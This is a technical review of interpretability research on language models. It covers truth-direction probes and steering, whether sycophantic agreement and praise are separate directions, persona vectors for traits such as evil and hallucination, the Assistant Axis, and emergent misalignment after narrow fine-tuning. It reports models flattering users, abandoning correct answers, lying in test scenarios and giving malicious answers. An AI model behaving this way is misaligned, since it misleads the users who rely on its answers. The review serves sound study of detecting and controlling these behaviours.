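The researchers then computed a difference-in-means direction from statements about cities, and added it to these activations while the model judged Spanish translations. If D is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, the effect on false statements is

effect = (D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

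An effect of 0 means that steering changed nothing, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises the −0.6 to 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or about 0.79. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the direction to false statements had an effect of 0.77, and subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.90 toward FALSE.

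This is good evidence of low-dimensional control, especially since the direction came from a different topic. But the evidence covers only verdicts on simple statements, and a model that changes its verdict won't necessarily become more truthful in conversation.

### Why the word "not" can reverse a truth direction

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two earlier methods of reading truth from activations and found that they failed to generalize in basic ways. For example, probes trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" failed on statements containing "not".

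Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions. A general direction g separates true from false statements of either kind. A polarity-sensitive direction p also separates them, but it points the opposite way for negated statements. The activations of true statements therefore differ from those of false ones along

g + p for affirmative statements

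g − p for negated statements

If g and p are at right angles, their lengths determine whether a probe trained on affirmative statements works on negated ones. The table gives three invented cases.

| g | p | Affirmative difference | Negated difference | Cosine similarity | The probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | −0.6 | Tends to reverse true and false |
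| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | Does no better than guessing |
| (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.6 | Tends to be right |

A classifier that uses both directions labeled 94% of simple statements correctly. It also reached 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe, in 52 scenarios that were more realistic and led a model to lie.

Newer work suggests that the second dimension is a stage in the model's computation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one about 10%, and probes trained on affirmative statements systematically reversed the labels of negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction explained about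 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the probes transferred well. These stages match the three rows of the table. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in Llama-2 13B, from opposite directions to perpendicular and then aligned ones.

However, a general direction may not be a single feature of the model. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger said he couldn't rule out that the direction combines several other features, because nobody can test every change of topic and wording.

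*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that truth lies on a single axis. Across 16 models, the probes' directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. This may be partly because the probes had a third category for statements that are neither. With that category, both directions also have to separate ordinary factual claims from everything else, so they could share a component even if a single axis distinguished true claims from false ones.

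### Truth in arithmetic, fiction and lies

Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions transfer poorly when a statement takes several steps to check. They trained a probe on statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", and tested it on similar statements about five cities. Its AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, was 0.57, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but along a different direction.

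Truth directions also depend on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones.

Perpendicular directions can suggest that a model has many unrelated representations of truth. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached roughly this conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, which studied probes that predict whether a model's own answers are correct. Training on a mixture of tasks didn't overcome the differences between them, and no combination of probes from other tasks matched one trained on the target task. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions from three question sets in five models and found no cosine similarity above 0.31.

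Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specific truth directions coexist. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others. These probes failed almost completely when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, or when the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest. But a single probe trained on all these cases performed well on each of them.

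The researchers also showed that ordinary cosine similarity poorly predicts whether probes transfer between datasets. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and two probes can differ greatly along directions in which the activations barely vary. A similarity measure weighted by how much the activations vary explained 98% of the differences in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The nearly perpendicular directions in other studies may therefore have more in common than they appear to.

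A probe can work on every subject tested even if the model has no general truth signal. Suppose true and false statements about geography lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while true and false statements about arithmetic lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) combines the two subjects' signals and separates true from false perfectly in both, even though the subjects share no signal. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be such a combination. If so, it might not work on a new kind of lie, because its accuracy depends on having included each subject in training.

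### Reading truth and controlling it

A direction that accurately separates true statements from false ones may steer poorly. Suppose a false statement of length L has the activation (L, L) and a true one has (L + 2, L), so the first coordinate depends on both truth and length, and the second only on length. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 0 for every false statement and 2 for every true one, so (1, −1) is a perfect probe. The difference-in-means direction is (2, 0), which separates them less reliably because long false statements can score higher than short true ones.

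Suppose a later layer uses x₁ to classify the statement as true or false. Adding a vector of length 1 along the difference-in-means direction raises x₁ by 1. Adding a vector of the same length along the probe direction raises x₁ by only about 0.71 and also lowers x₂, so the rest of the model processes the statement as if it were shorter.

Marks and Tegmark found a large gap of this kind in Llama 2. The table shows how directions from two methods and two sets of training texts affected the model's verdicts about Spanish translations. The "likely text" set contrasted probable endings with improbable ones and had nothing to do with facts.

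| Training texts and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, linear probe | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Likely text, linear probe | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text, difference-in-means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the smaller model, the two directions from statements about cities classified the translations about equally well, but the difference-in-means had a far larger effect. The difference-in-means from likely text also had a large effect, though probes trained on that text generally classified statements poorly. True translations tend to be likely text, so this direction may have worked by making statements look more plausible.

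Part of the gap may come from the vectors' lengths. The researchers scaled each direction so that adding it would give the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. If a probe's direction is at an angle φ to the difference-in-means vector, its scaled vector is only cos φ times as long as that vector, so adding it changes the model's activations less.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made a fairer comparison. They tested a family of directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B:

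w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Δμ is the difference-in-means, Σ describes how the activations vary within the true and false groups, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w gives little weight to directions in which the activations vary widely within each group. As λ grows, w approaches the difference-in-means. The researchers adjusted the strength of each direction so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

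The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering with them toward true answers on TruthfulQA had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference-in-means direction, which was a much less accurate probe. The size of this gap depends on the concept, since the best probe for sentiment steered about as well as the difference-in-means direction.

Li and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2023. Shifting attention heads along their probes' directions produced true and informative answers 34.8% of the time, compared with 42.3% for difference-in-means directions. General truth directions can also be good for detecting truth but bad for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-odds of the correct answer against a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-odds by 0.05 on average, or the odds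 by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log-odds by 0.07. These effects are small, and testing only factual questions may have disadvantaged the general direction.

Directions for reading a concept also transferred between models more reliably than directions for steering. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to learn a linear map from one model's activations to another's, then used the map to transfer their directions. The transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The difference-in-means directions kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The maps fitted texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text, so some of this loss may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

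### Truthfulness compared with refusal

Truthful answers have no wording in common, whereas the signals that lead to a refusal have to converge on a few stock openings. "Canberra" is right for one question and wrong for another, so a vector that is the same for every question can't supply the answer and can only change how the model uses information it already has.

Truth directions work best when the prompt asks for a verdict, which creates a distinctive output. Marks and Tegmark found large effects using prompts that called for TRUE or FALSE. Ahmad and colleagues also used judgments about statements when they found a few neurons that carry much of a model's true-or-false verdict.

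Admitting ignorance also has a distinctive output. Steering can reduce a model's false answers without increasing its correct ones. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward "unknown" on factual questions, the rate at which the models declined to answer rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on confident errors. Steering corrected 3% to 11% of wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly in at least one of five other attempts, about as many as a random direction did.

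These results suggest that a few directions can control a model's verdicts on simple statements, but have weaker control over its open-ended answers. They offer little evidence that these behaviors are localized to specific components, because steering can work with different sets of attention heads, and the patching experiments identified tokens and layers rather than components.

These results are also evidence against any single direction being complete. After Ying and colleagues erased the information that linear probes could use to read one type of truth, new probes could still read the other types perfectly. That experiment tests what the activations encode, but not what the model needs to judge a statement. Marks and Tegmark added and subtracted their directions but didn't ablate them, so their results don't show whether a model could still tell true statements from false ones without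 the direction.

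## Whether sycophancy is one direction or several

Ying and colleagues found that general truth probes fail when a model changes its answer to agree with a user. Researchers call this sycophancy, but they also use the word for flattery and for giving up a correct answer under pressure. A vector that steers "sycophancy" could therefore affect one behavior or several.

### An early vector and two tests of it

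Panickssery and colleagues treated sycophancy as a single behavior. They made their vector from 1,000 pairs of prompts, using opinion questions from two datasets, one on language technology research and one on politics. In one question, a user says he is a committed Sikh and asks which of two statements about Sikhism the model agrees with more. One of the statements fits his beliefs better than the other.

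They tested the vector on 50 held-out multiple-choice questions. They also wrote open-ended questions, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 to 10.

| Test | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Llama 2 7B (probability of the sycophantic answer) | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 2 13B (same measure) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Open-ended, Llama 2 7B (score out of 10) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |

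Subtracting the vector reduced sycophancy in both tests, but adding it raised sycophancy only in the open-ended answers. Even there, the score stayed near the bottom of the scale.

The two tests may have measured different things. The multiple-choice questions measured only whether the model sided with the user. GPT-4's instructions also mentioned agreeableness and sounding good to the user, so a warmer tone could have raised the score. When a user proposed eating dessert at every meal, the steered model called it a great idea and a fun way to mix things up.

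### Separating agreement from praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that repeats this answer shows sycophantic agreement, whereas repeating a correct answer of 6 would be genuine agreement. Calling the user brilliant is sycophantic praise whether or not the user's answer is correct.

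The researchers used nine datasets, one of simple arithmetic and eight of factual statements. They varied whether the user's claim was correct and, separately, whether the reply contained praise. To avoid confusing sycophancy with ignorance, they kept only questions the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time when no user had offered an opinion. They introduced the users as professors, so that praise for simple subtraction would clearly be excessive.

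They then computed a difference-in-means direction for each behavior from activations at the end of the reply. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity began to fall around layer 10 and was about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with similarities below 0.2. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

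The split between the two kinds of agreement doesn't have to mean that the model has two mechanisms for agreeing. A sycophantic reply is false and a genuine one is true, and models represent the truth of simple statements in their middle layers. Suppose a model represents only whether a reply agrees, with strength a, and whether it is true, with strength t. The direction for genuine agreement is then proportional to (a, t) and the one for sycophantic agreement to (a, −t), so their cosine similarity is

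(a² − t²) / (a² + t²)

This similarity is 1 in early layers, where the model hasn't yet computed what is true and t is 0, and it falls to 0 when t equals a. The measured similarities fit this account as well as they fit two separate kinds of agreement.

### Steering one behavior at a time

Vennemeyer and colleagues next added each vector to one layer at a time and measured all three behaviors. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over all layers.

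| Model | Behavior steered | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
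| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

These figures are good evidence that praise is separate from agreement, but much weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Before steering, the models agreed with every correct claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A vector for agreement in general would have given the same results, because adding it couldn't raise genuine agreement above its maximum and subtracting it couldn't push sycophantic agreement below zero.

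A harder test, with 2,451 questions about common misconceptions, left more room for change. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's false claim (sycophantic agreement) in 49.8% of cases and with a true claim (genuine agreement) in 6.2%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered it by 4.5 points and lowered genuine agreement by 0.2. Steering toward genuine agreement raised it by 2.9 points and raised sycophantic agreement by 0.9. These effects are small, even with vectors eight times as strong as before, but they suggest that steering can change the two separately.

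In longer conversations, the results depended on the measure. Adding the vector for sycophantic agreement made the model give in to a false assumption 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. But the two vectors had similar effects on the number of times the model changed its position, raising it by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

Neither of these outside tests measures praise in natural conversation, a limit the researchers acknowledge. The tests could show only that steering agreement didn't create praise and that steering praise didn't change agreement. A follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), measured how often models praise users more than their contributions deserve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning but 0.3% of replies about chemistry. The study shows that excessive praise occurs outside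 artificial examples, but it didn't involve steering.

### What removing the directions leaves

To test whether the behaviors are separate, Vennemeyer and colleagues took each behavior's directions from all the datasets and removed the subspace spanned by those directions from the activations. They then tested whether the original directions could still detect each behavior. In the later layers, removing one behavior's subspace reduced detection of that behavior to chance but left the other two detectable. In the early layers, removing the subspace for one kind of agreement also made the other kind harder to detect.

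The drop to chance is almost guaranteed, because the researchers removed the same directions they used for detection. It doesn't show that the information was gone, since a newly trained probe might have found it elsewhere. The survival of the other behaviors is more informative, as is a further test in which the researchers removed the subspaces for two behaviors and could still steer the third.

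These experiments measured detection and steering but did not test whether removing a direction stops a model from being sycophantic, so they don't show whether the directions account for all of its sycophancy. The researchers also note that they studied only three behaviors and used only linear methods, so the behaviors could still share a nonlinear mechanism.

### How one vector can steer separate behaviors

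A single "sycophancy vector" can work even if agreement and praise are separate. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite an argument from EleutherAI, a research group, that difference-in-means vectors are the best choice in the worst case, when nobody knows exactly how a model encodes a concept. A simpler explanation is that an average of mixed examples points partly toward each behavior in the mixture.

Suppose a model agrees with false claims when x₁ is at least 2 and flatters the user when x₂ is at least 2. Ordinary replies lie at (0, 0), agreeing ones at (4, 0) and flattering ones at (0, 4). A researcher collects "sycophantic" replies, of which three quarters agree and one quarter flatter. The difference-in-means is

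r = ¾ × (4, 0) + ¼ × (0, 4) = (3, 1)

| Starting point | Change | Result | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), ordinary | Add r | (3, 1) | Agrees |
| (0, 0), ordinary | Add 2r | (6, 2) | Agrees and flatters |
| (4, 0), agreeing | Subtract r | (1, −1) | Neither |
| (0, 4), flattering | Subtract r | (−3, 3) | Still flatters |

Nothing in this model represents sycophancy in general. A researcher who tests only agreement would find that subtracting r removes it, and would miss the flattery that remains. Trait vectors, including the one for sycophancy, could also be mixtures of this kind.

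Panickssery and colleagues' vector could easily mix deference with ordinary agreement, because many opinion questions have no correct answer. It probably doesn't mix agreement with praise, since the two prompts in each pair differed only in the answer letter.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found a mixture like this in Llama 3 8B. Buchan gave the model opposite opinions on the same topic, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats", and counted the topic as sycophantic if the model usually agreed with both. Buchan then built a vector from the average difference between agreeing and disagreeing, whatever the reason.

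When the prompt asked the model to chat like a friend, it agreed 93% of the time on sycophantic topics, and steering against agreement reduced this by 89%. The steering also reduced agreement with correct facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% from a similar starting rate. With a neutral prompt, steering at half the strength lowered agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%.

Sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different subspaces in the activations, but the steering vector overlapped with both about equally. Buchan suspects that the vector's unequal effects on them arise as the model generates its reply. Alternatively, the model may agree with facts by a wider margin. Two answers can both have a probability near 100% and still need very different amounts of steering to reverse.

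Buchan's result is compatible with the more selective steering in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments, because Buchan pooled both kinds of agreement and steered at an early layer (8 of 32). Vennemeyer and colleagues found that early layers barely distinguish the two kinds.

### Sycophancy as a sum of traits

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, proposed another way to divide sycophancy. They suggested that it might be a sum of directions for personality traits, taken from a six-factor model of human personality called HEXACO. One of their proposed formulas is

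sycophancy = flexibility + sentimentality − inquisitiveness

They predicted that adding this combination would make a model agree more often, but left the steering experiments for later. They tested only how similar a sycophancy vector was to vectors for the six main personality traits, in four models of up to 3 billion parameters. It was closest to extraversion. It also resembled honesty-humility, which is surprising because people who flatter others to get what they want score low on that trait.

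*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), by the same researchers, prompted Gemma 2 9B to play people who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, instead of adding trait vectors. An automatic judge often confused the replies, but linear probes told the three modes apart perfectly from layer 14 onward. Each mode had its own prompt, which may have made them easier to tell apart, but the probes were still 96.7% accurate at layer 18 when only the situation encouraged a mode.

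The modes also shared a dominant direction, which the researchers give as the reason one vector can steer them all. But they subtracted the same neutral persona from each mode, which can create a shared direction even if the modes have little in common. For example, two modes at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but measured from a neutral persona at (−3, −3), they become (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a cosine similarity of 0.96.

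Adding a mode's eight directions to the neutral persona reproduced 98% of the shift in behavior for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing a mode's directions had less than 7% of the effect of wiping out the whole layer. Approval-seeking had the most compact directions, but none of the 96 attention heads tested was specific to it, so a few directions again controlled a behavior that was not localized to particular components.

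### Whether narrower behaviors are more localized

The separation results could also mean that sycophancy looks spread out only because the label covers several behaviors, each of them localized. Research on a single kind of sycophancy offers some support for this.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user asks whether they are sure. Steering a small set of middle-layer heads lowered the rate of these reversals from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma 3 4B. Steering heads worked better than steering the residual stream or MLPs. They compared their vectors with random directions, but this does not rule out that well-chosen edits could also work at random heads, as Wang and Veitch showed for truthfulness.

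Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* because they disabled heads instead of steering them. They used science questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. The user's opinion reached the prompt's last token around layer 12, several layers before the model settled on an answer. Disabling a few early heads that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy when the user gave no opinion. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, more heads carried the opinion.

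Eight of the ten most important early heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. Eight also stayed the same when the user gave the opinion only after the model had answered, but only four did when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Several of the other heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer. So even sycophantic agreement involves at least two partly different sets of components.

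The heads that carry an opinion may not be specific to sycophancy either. Chen and colleagues studied false opinions, but the same heads would probably carry correct ones. If so, disabling them could also stop a model from accepting a correction when its own answer is wrong.

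## Trait vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination

A trait vector, or persona vector, is a steering direction for a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. The usual method for finding one comes from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues. *Steering at the Source*, a 2026 paper by Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, describes the method and uses it to investigate where in a model these traits arise.

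### How the persona-vector method works

To find a vector for evil, researchers write five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model to be cruel or to enjoy suffering, and the other tells it to be kind. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts. The researchers average the activations over all the answer tokens for each kind of prompt, then subtract the kind prompts' average from the evil prompts' average. They add a multiple of the resulting vector at every token while the model answers 20 new questions. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for evil and, separately, for coherence.

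Izawa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Three people compared pairs of answers and agreed with its trait scores 92.8% of the time and its coherence scores 91.7% of the time. But one answer in each pair had scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30, so the check doesn't show how well the judge ranks similar answers.

The method also works with descriptions instead of instructions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts it to base models by describing a character called Alex and having the model continue a text about him. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extends the method to 53 traits to study which behaviors a model expresses, hides or resists.

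The prompts define the trait in every version. The sycophancy prompts ask for both praise and agreement, so their vector may combine the behaviors that Vennemeyer and colleagues steered separately.

### A collapse that knowledge tests miss

Izawa and colleagues studied six traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humor, passion and a defeatist persona they called "loser". Adding a vector to the residual stream strengthened the trait at first but soon ruined the text. The table shows how one answer about recycling changed when Qwen had already been instructed to be funny.

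| Steering strength α | Humor score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

At the highest steering strengths, much of the answer repeated the word "like". The judge still gave it 55.9 for humor, so a trait score means little without a coherence score.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at steering strengths that ruined the model's writing. This is probably because a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, whereas in a long answer each distorted word affects the words that follow. A stable MMLU score therefore suggests that the model has kept its knowledge, but it is weak evidence that the model can still write.

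### Three heads for six traits

To find where the traits arise, Izawa and colleagues computed a separate vector at the input and output of every attention layer and MLP. In the residual stream, the vector's direction changed gradually through the early layers, changed sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed nearly the same. Activations on ordinary text didn't show the same sharp change, although Qwen's showed a weaker version of it. When the researchers steered the output of one attention layer or MLP at a time, only that attention layer had a large effect in each model, except that steering for hallucination in Qwen worked best at layer 19.

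They next looked at individual heads. An attention layer's output is the sum of what its heads write, so its trait vector v is the sum of the heads' own vectors v₁, v₂ and so on. The score of head i is the dot product

sᵢ = vᵢ · v

For example, if three heads contribute (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, −1), then v = (4, 0) and the scores are 12, 4 and 0. They add up to 16, the squared length of v, so each score measures a head's share of the total.

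In each model, the same three heads scored highly for all six traits. Steering any of them raised the trait scores, and heads with higher scores tended to have more effect. The test method partly explains this link, because the researchers multiplied each head's vector by the same number, so heads with longer vectors were steered more strongly.

The ablation is better evidence. Izawa and colleagues told Qwen to display a trait, then set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then also in layers 15 and 19. The trait scores dropped sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Zeroing random heads, or high-scoring heads in two layers where steering had little effect, hardly changed the trait scores. This supports component localization for traits that a prompt requests, but the ablated heads span three layers and outnumber the three heads the researchers steered.

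Steering only the three heads also damaged the text less. To compare locations, the researchers averaged the highest trait scores they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or more. For humor in Qwen, this average was 60.7 with the three heads, 29.6 with the residual stream after the attention layer, and 17.8 with the residual stream after the MLP. They raised and lowered each of the six traits, and steering the heads worked best in 11 of the 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of the 12 in Llama.

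The exceptions in Llama came when the researchers amplified the harmful traits. For hallucination, steering the heads scored 38.5, compared with 56.3 for steering the residual stream after attention. Steering the heads toward harmful traits also sometimes hurt MMLU scores and instruction-following more than steering the residual stream did. Izawa and colleagues concluded that harmful answers draw on circuits that overlap with those for reasoning, and are not just a matter of style.

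Steering was less localized in two larger models. In Gemma 3 12B, it worked well at six attention layers. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it worked at three, and the best one depended on the trait. The larger models also had different architectures, so size may not be the cause.

### Why the same heads might serve every trait

The same three heads are involved in evil, humor and passion, so they may carry whatever manner the model has adopted rather than produce any particular trait. If so, disabling them would suppress all three traits even though none originates there. In the steering experiments, the heads stayed the same while the vector changed, so the vector determined which trait appeared.

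The channel might start at the system prompt. Izawa and colleagues used system prompts to extract every trait vector, and they tested ablation on traits that a prompt had requested. Information from the prompt can reach the words of the answer only through attention. Poonia and Jain found in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* that early MLPs turn the words describing a persona into richer representations, and that attention layers in the middle of the model then use these representations to shape the answer. *Tracing the Persona Circuit* describes a similar sequence, in which the model gathers clues about a character, combines them into a stable intention and puts that intention into words.

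The heads don't seem to carry every kind of instruction, since zeroing those in layer 20 didn't lower Qwen's score on an instruction-following test. That would mean they specifically carry instructions about character or style.

Traits that share heads may still differ a great deal in their features, because one head can write many different features. Murugan's *Persona Subgraphs* compared eight personas in Gemma 2 2B and found that they shared only 21.3% of their sparse autoencoder features on average. But the studies of heads and features used different models and personas, so the comparison is only suggestive.

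### A shared direction away from the assistant

Trait vectors could also use the same heads because they point in partly the same direction. Izawa and colleagues began every neutral prompt by calling the model a helpful assistant, so every trait vector measures a departure from the same starting point. This can make unrelated traits look alike, as in Jain and colleagues' comparison of three kinds of sycophancy.

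Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found that this departure is the main way characters differ inside a model. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and computed an average activation for each role. Between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among these averages.

The largest dimension ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the roles fell in a similar order in all three models. The models' ordinary activations lay at the consultant end, 3% of the way in from the extreme, but nowhere near the extremes of the other dimensions. When the researchers used 240 traits instead of roles, the largest dimension again ran from assistant-like traits, such as calm and conscientious, to traits such as flippant and bitter.

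Lu and colleagues then subtracted a model's average activations when playing roles from its average activations as the ordinary assistant, and called the result the Assistant Axis. Steering models away from the assistant made them more likely to take on other identities. For example, Qwen3 32B, when told to act as an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

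A trait vector might therefore work partly by weakening the assistant persona, making it easier for the model to take on the trait. But distance from the assistant doesn't determine which trait appears. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant along the axis, yet the model gave more harmful answers when playing the demon.

To keep models in character, the researchers set a minimum τ for the component along the axis, whose unit vector is v:

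h′ = h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, the formula raises an activation h with a component of 3 to 5 and leaves a component of 7 unchanged. With the best settings tested, which covered 8 layers in Qwen3 32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B, this reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of other abilities. The remaining 40% or so must have some other source, so drifting away from the assistant does not fully explain harmful role-play.

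The axis seems to exist before assistant training. When the base version of Gemma 2 27B was run on the same role-play answers, its activations varied along nearly identical dimensions. Steering base models toward the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose.

### Evil that comes from fine-tuning

In all of these experiments, a prompt induced the trait, but training can also induce it. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow domain, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

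Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that models made misaligned by fine-tuning on different data share a direction. They computed it by subtracting a fine-tuned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding this difference to an ordinary model's activations made the model misaligned, and ablating it from models fine-tuned on other data made them more aligned. Directions from different training sets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

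Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the shared direction depends on the format of the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46.

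They also ablated directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. The table shows the results alongside those from *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026), which tested individual heads. The two studies used different questions and judges, so their percentages aren't comparable.

| Model and harmful training data | Change to the fine-tuned model | Misaligned answers before | After |
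|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, medical | Ablate its own direction | 4.48% | 1.30% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, medical | Ablate the direction from insecure code | 4.48% | 15.28% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, medical | Restore five heads | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, financial | Restore five heads | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extreme sports | Restore five heads | 41.7% | 11.1% |

Ablating the medical model's own direction removed about 70% of its misaligned answers, but ablating the other direction more than tripled them. The other direction may help restrain misalignment in the medical model, or setting it to zero may itself act as an unusual signal. Li and colleagues report no comparison with a random direction, so the increase could also come from general disruption, although they counted only coherent answers. Whatever the cause, the result is evidence against a single direction that produces misalignment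 in every fine-tuned model.

Haseeb and Tahir looked for the components that produce the misaligned direction. For each of their three models, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations toward that direction. Three heads made the top five in every model. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the same heads' outputs from the original model. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers in this way left misalignment at 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%, so the choice of heads mattered.

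This is fairly good evidence of component localization for a trait that no prompt requested, though the test used only nine questions. Between a quarter and three fifths of the misaligned answers remained, so these heads do not account for all of the misalignment. They also may not be where the trait originates, because restoring a head also removes any changes it passes on from earlier layers. All three training sets consisted of advice, the format in which Li and colleagues found that directions converge, so a model trained on insecure code might use other heads.

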